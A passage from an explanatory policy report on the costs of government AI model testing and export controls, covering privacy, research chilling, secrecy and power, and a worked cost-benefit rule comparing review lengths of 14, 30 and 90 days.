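Controls also reduce privacy, a loss that neither the budgets nor the trade figures include. Customer checks and records of computing use reveal who is building what. Controls based on nationality also require companies to check their own staff. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out whether any foreign employee or contractor could reach a restricted model, even through an ordinary coding tool.

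Researchers may give up lawful work if the rules are unclear. American suppliers dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, and a university could similarly turn away a foreign colleague it is legally allowed to work with. Researchers can also lose public information about models. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the new order, and AP reported in November that CAISI had published nothing since.

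Secrecy gives more power to the officials who can see the test results. According to Transformer, CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model shortly before the June shutdown but had little influence on the decision, which came out of "a war of influence" among people close to the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and leaves decisions to the executive branch. Others told AP that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI prominence and money.

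Companies can gain power too. Under the June order, the government and the developer jointly choose the trusted partners that get early access to a model, so a favored bank may get a useful security tool before its competitors. Small developers are in a weaker position because they have fewer staff to deal with officials.

### When a test is worth its cost

Testing pays if the chance of severe harm from a release (*p*), the share of it that testing averts (*r*) and the size of the harm (*H*) multiply to more than the full cost (*C*):

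*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

If *C* is $1 billion, *H* is $100 billion and *r* is 0.3, then *p* must exceed 1 / (0.3 × 100), or about 3.3% per release. These values are illustrative, and changing any of them can change the threshold a lot.

| Cost of testing | Harm | Share averted | Chance of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 billion | 0.3 | 3.3% |
| $100 million | $100 billion | 0.3 | 0.33% |
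| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 0.3 | 0.33% |
| $1 billion | $100 billion | 0.1 | 10% |

If testing cost $1 billion, almost all of that would come from delay, because the tests and staff cost only millions. Letting officials test a model while the developer finishes its own work could therefore do much more to make testing worthwhile than buying cheaper tests.

The same rule applies to the dispute over whether a review should last 14, 30 or 90 days. Suppose each 30 days of delay costs $1 billion, and reviews of those lengths avert 20%, 30% and 40% of the harm. Extending the review from 14 to 30 days costs about $530 million and averts another 10%, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 5.3%. Extending it from 30 to 90 days also averts another 10% but costs $2 billion, so *p* would have to be above 20%. Under these assumptions, a 14-day review could be worthwhile even if a longer one is not, because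 it only requires *p* to be above 2.3%.

The least known value is *p*. Officials can estimate *C* from delays and budgets, study *r* by checking which problems outside testers find that developers missed, and work out *H* for particular scenarios, such as a long power cut. But they have no record of $100 billion disasters caused by model releases from which to calculate *p*. Even 100 releases without such a disaster would show only, at 95% confidence, that the chance is below about 3% per release, which is close to the level at which testing pays for itself in the first example. Past releases are also a poor guide to more capable models.

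The rule can be adapted to export controls, though the result is even rougher. The $130 billion loss in market value averages $10 billion a year over the 13 years that the New York Fed study covers. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, controls at that price would have to reduce its annual probability by one percentage point to pay for themselves. But most of the listings in the study had other purposes, such as keeping technology from China's military, so only part of that cost should be attributed to AI safety.
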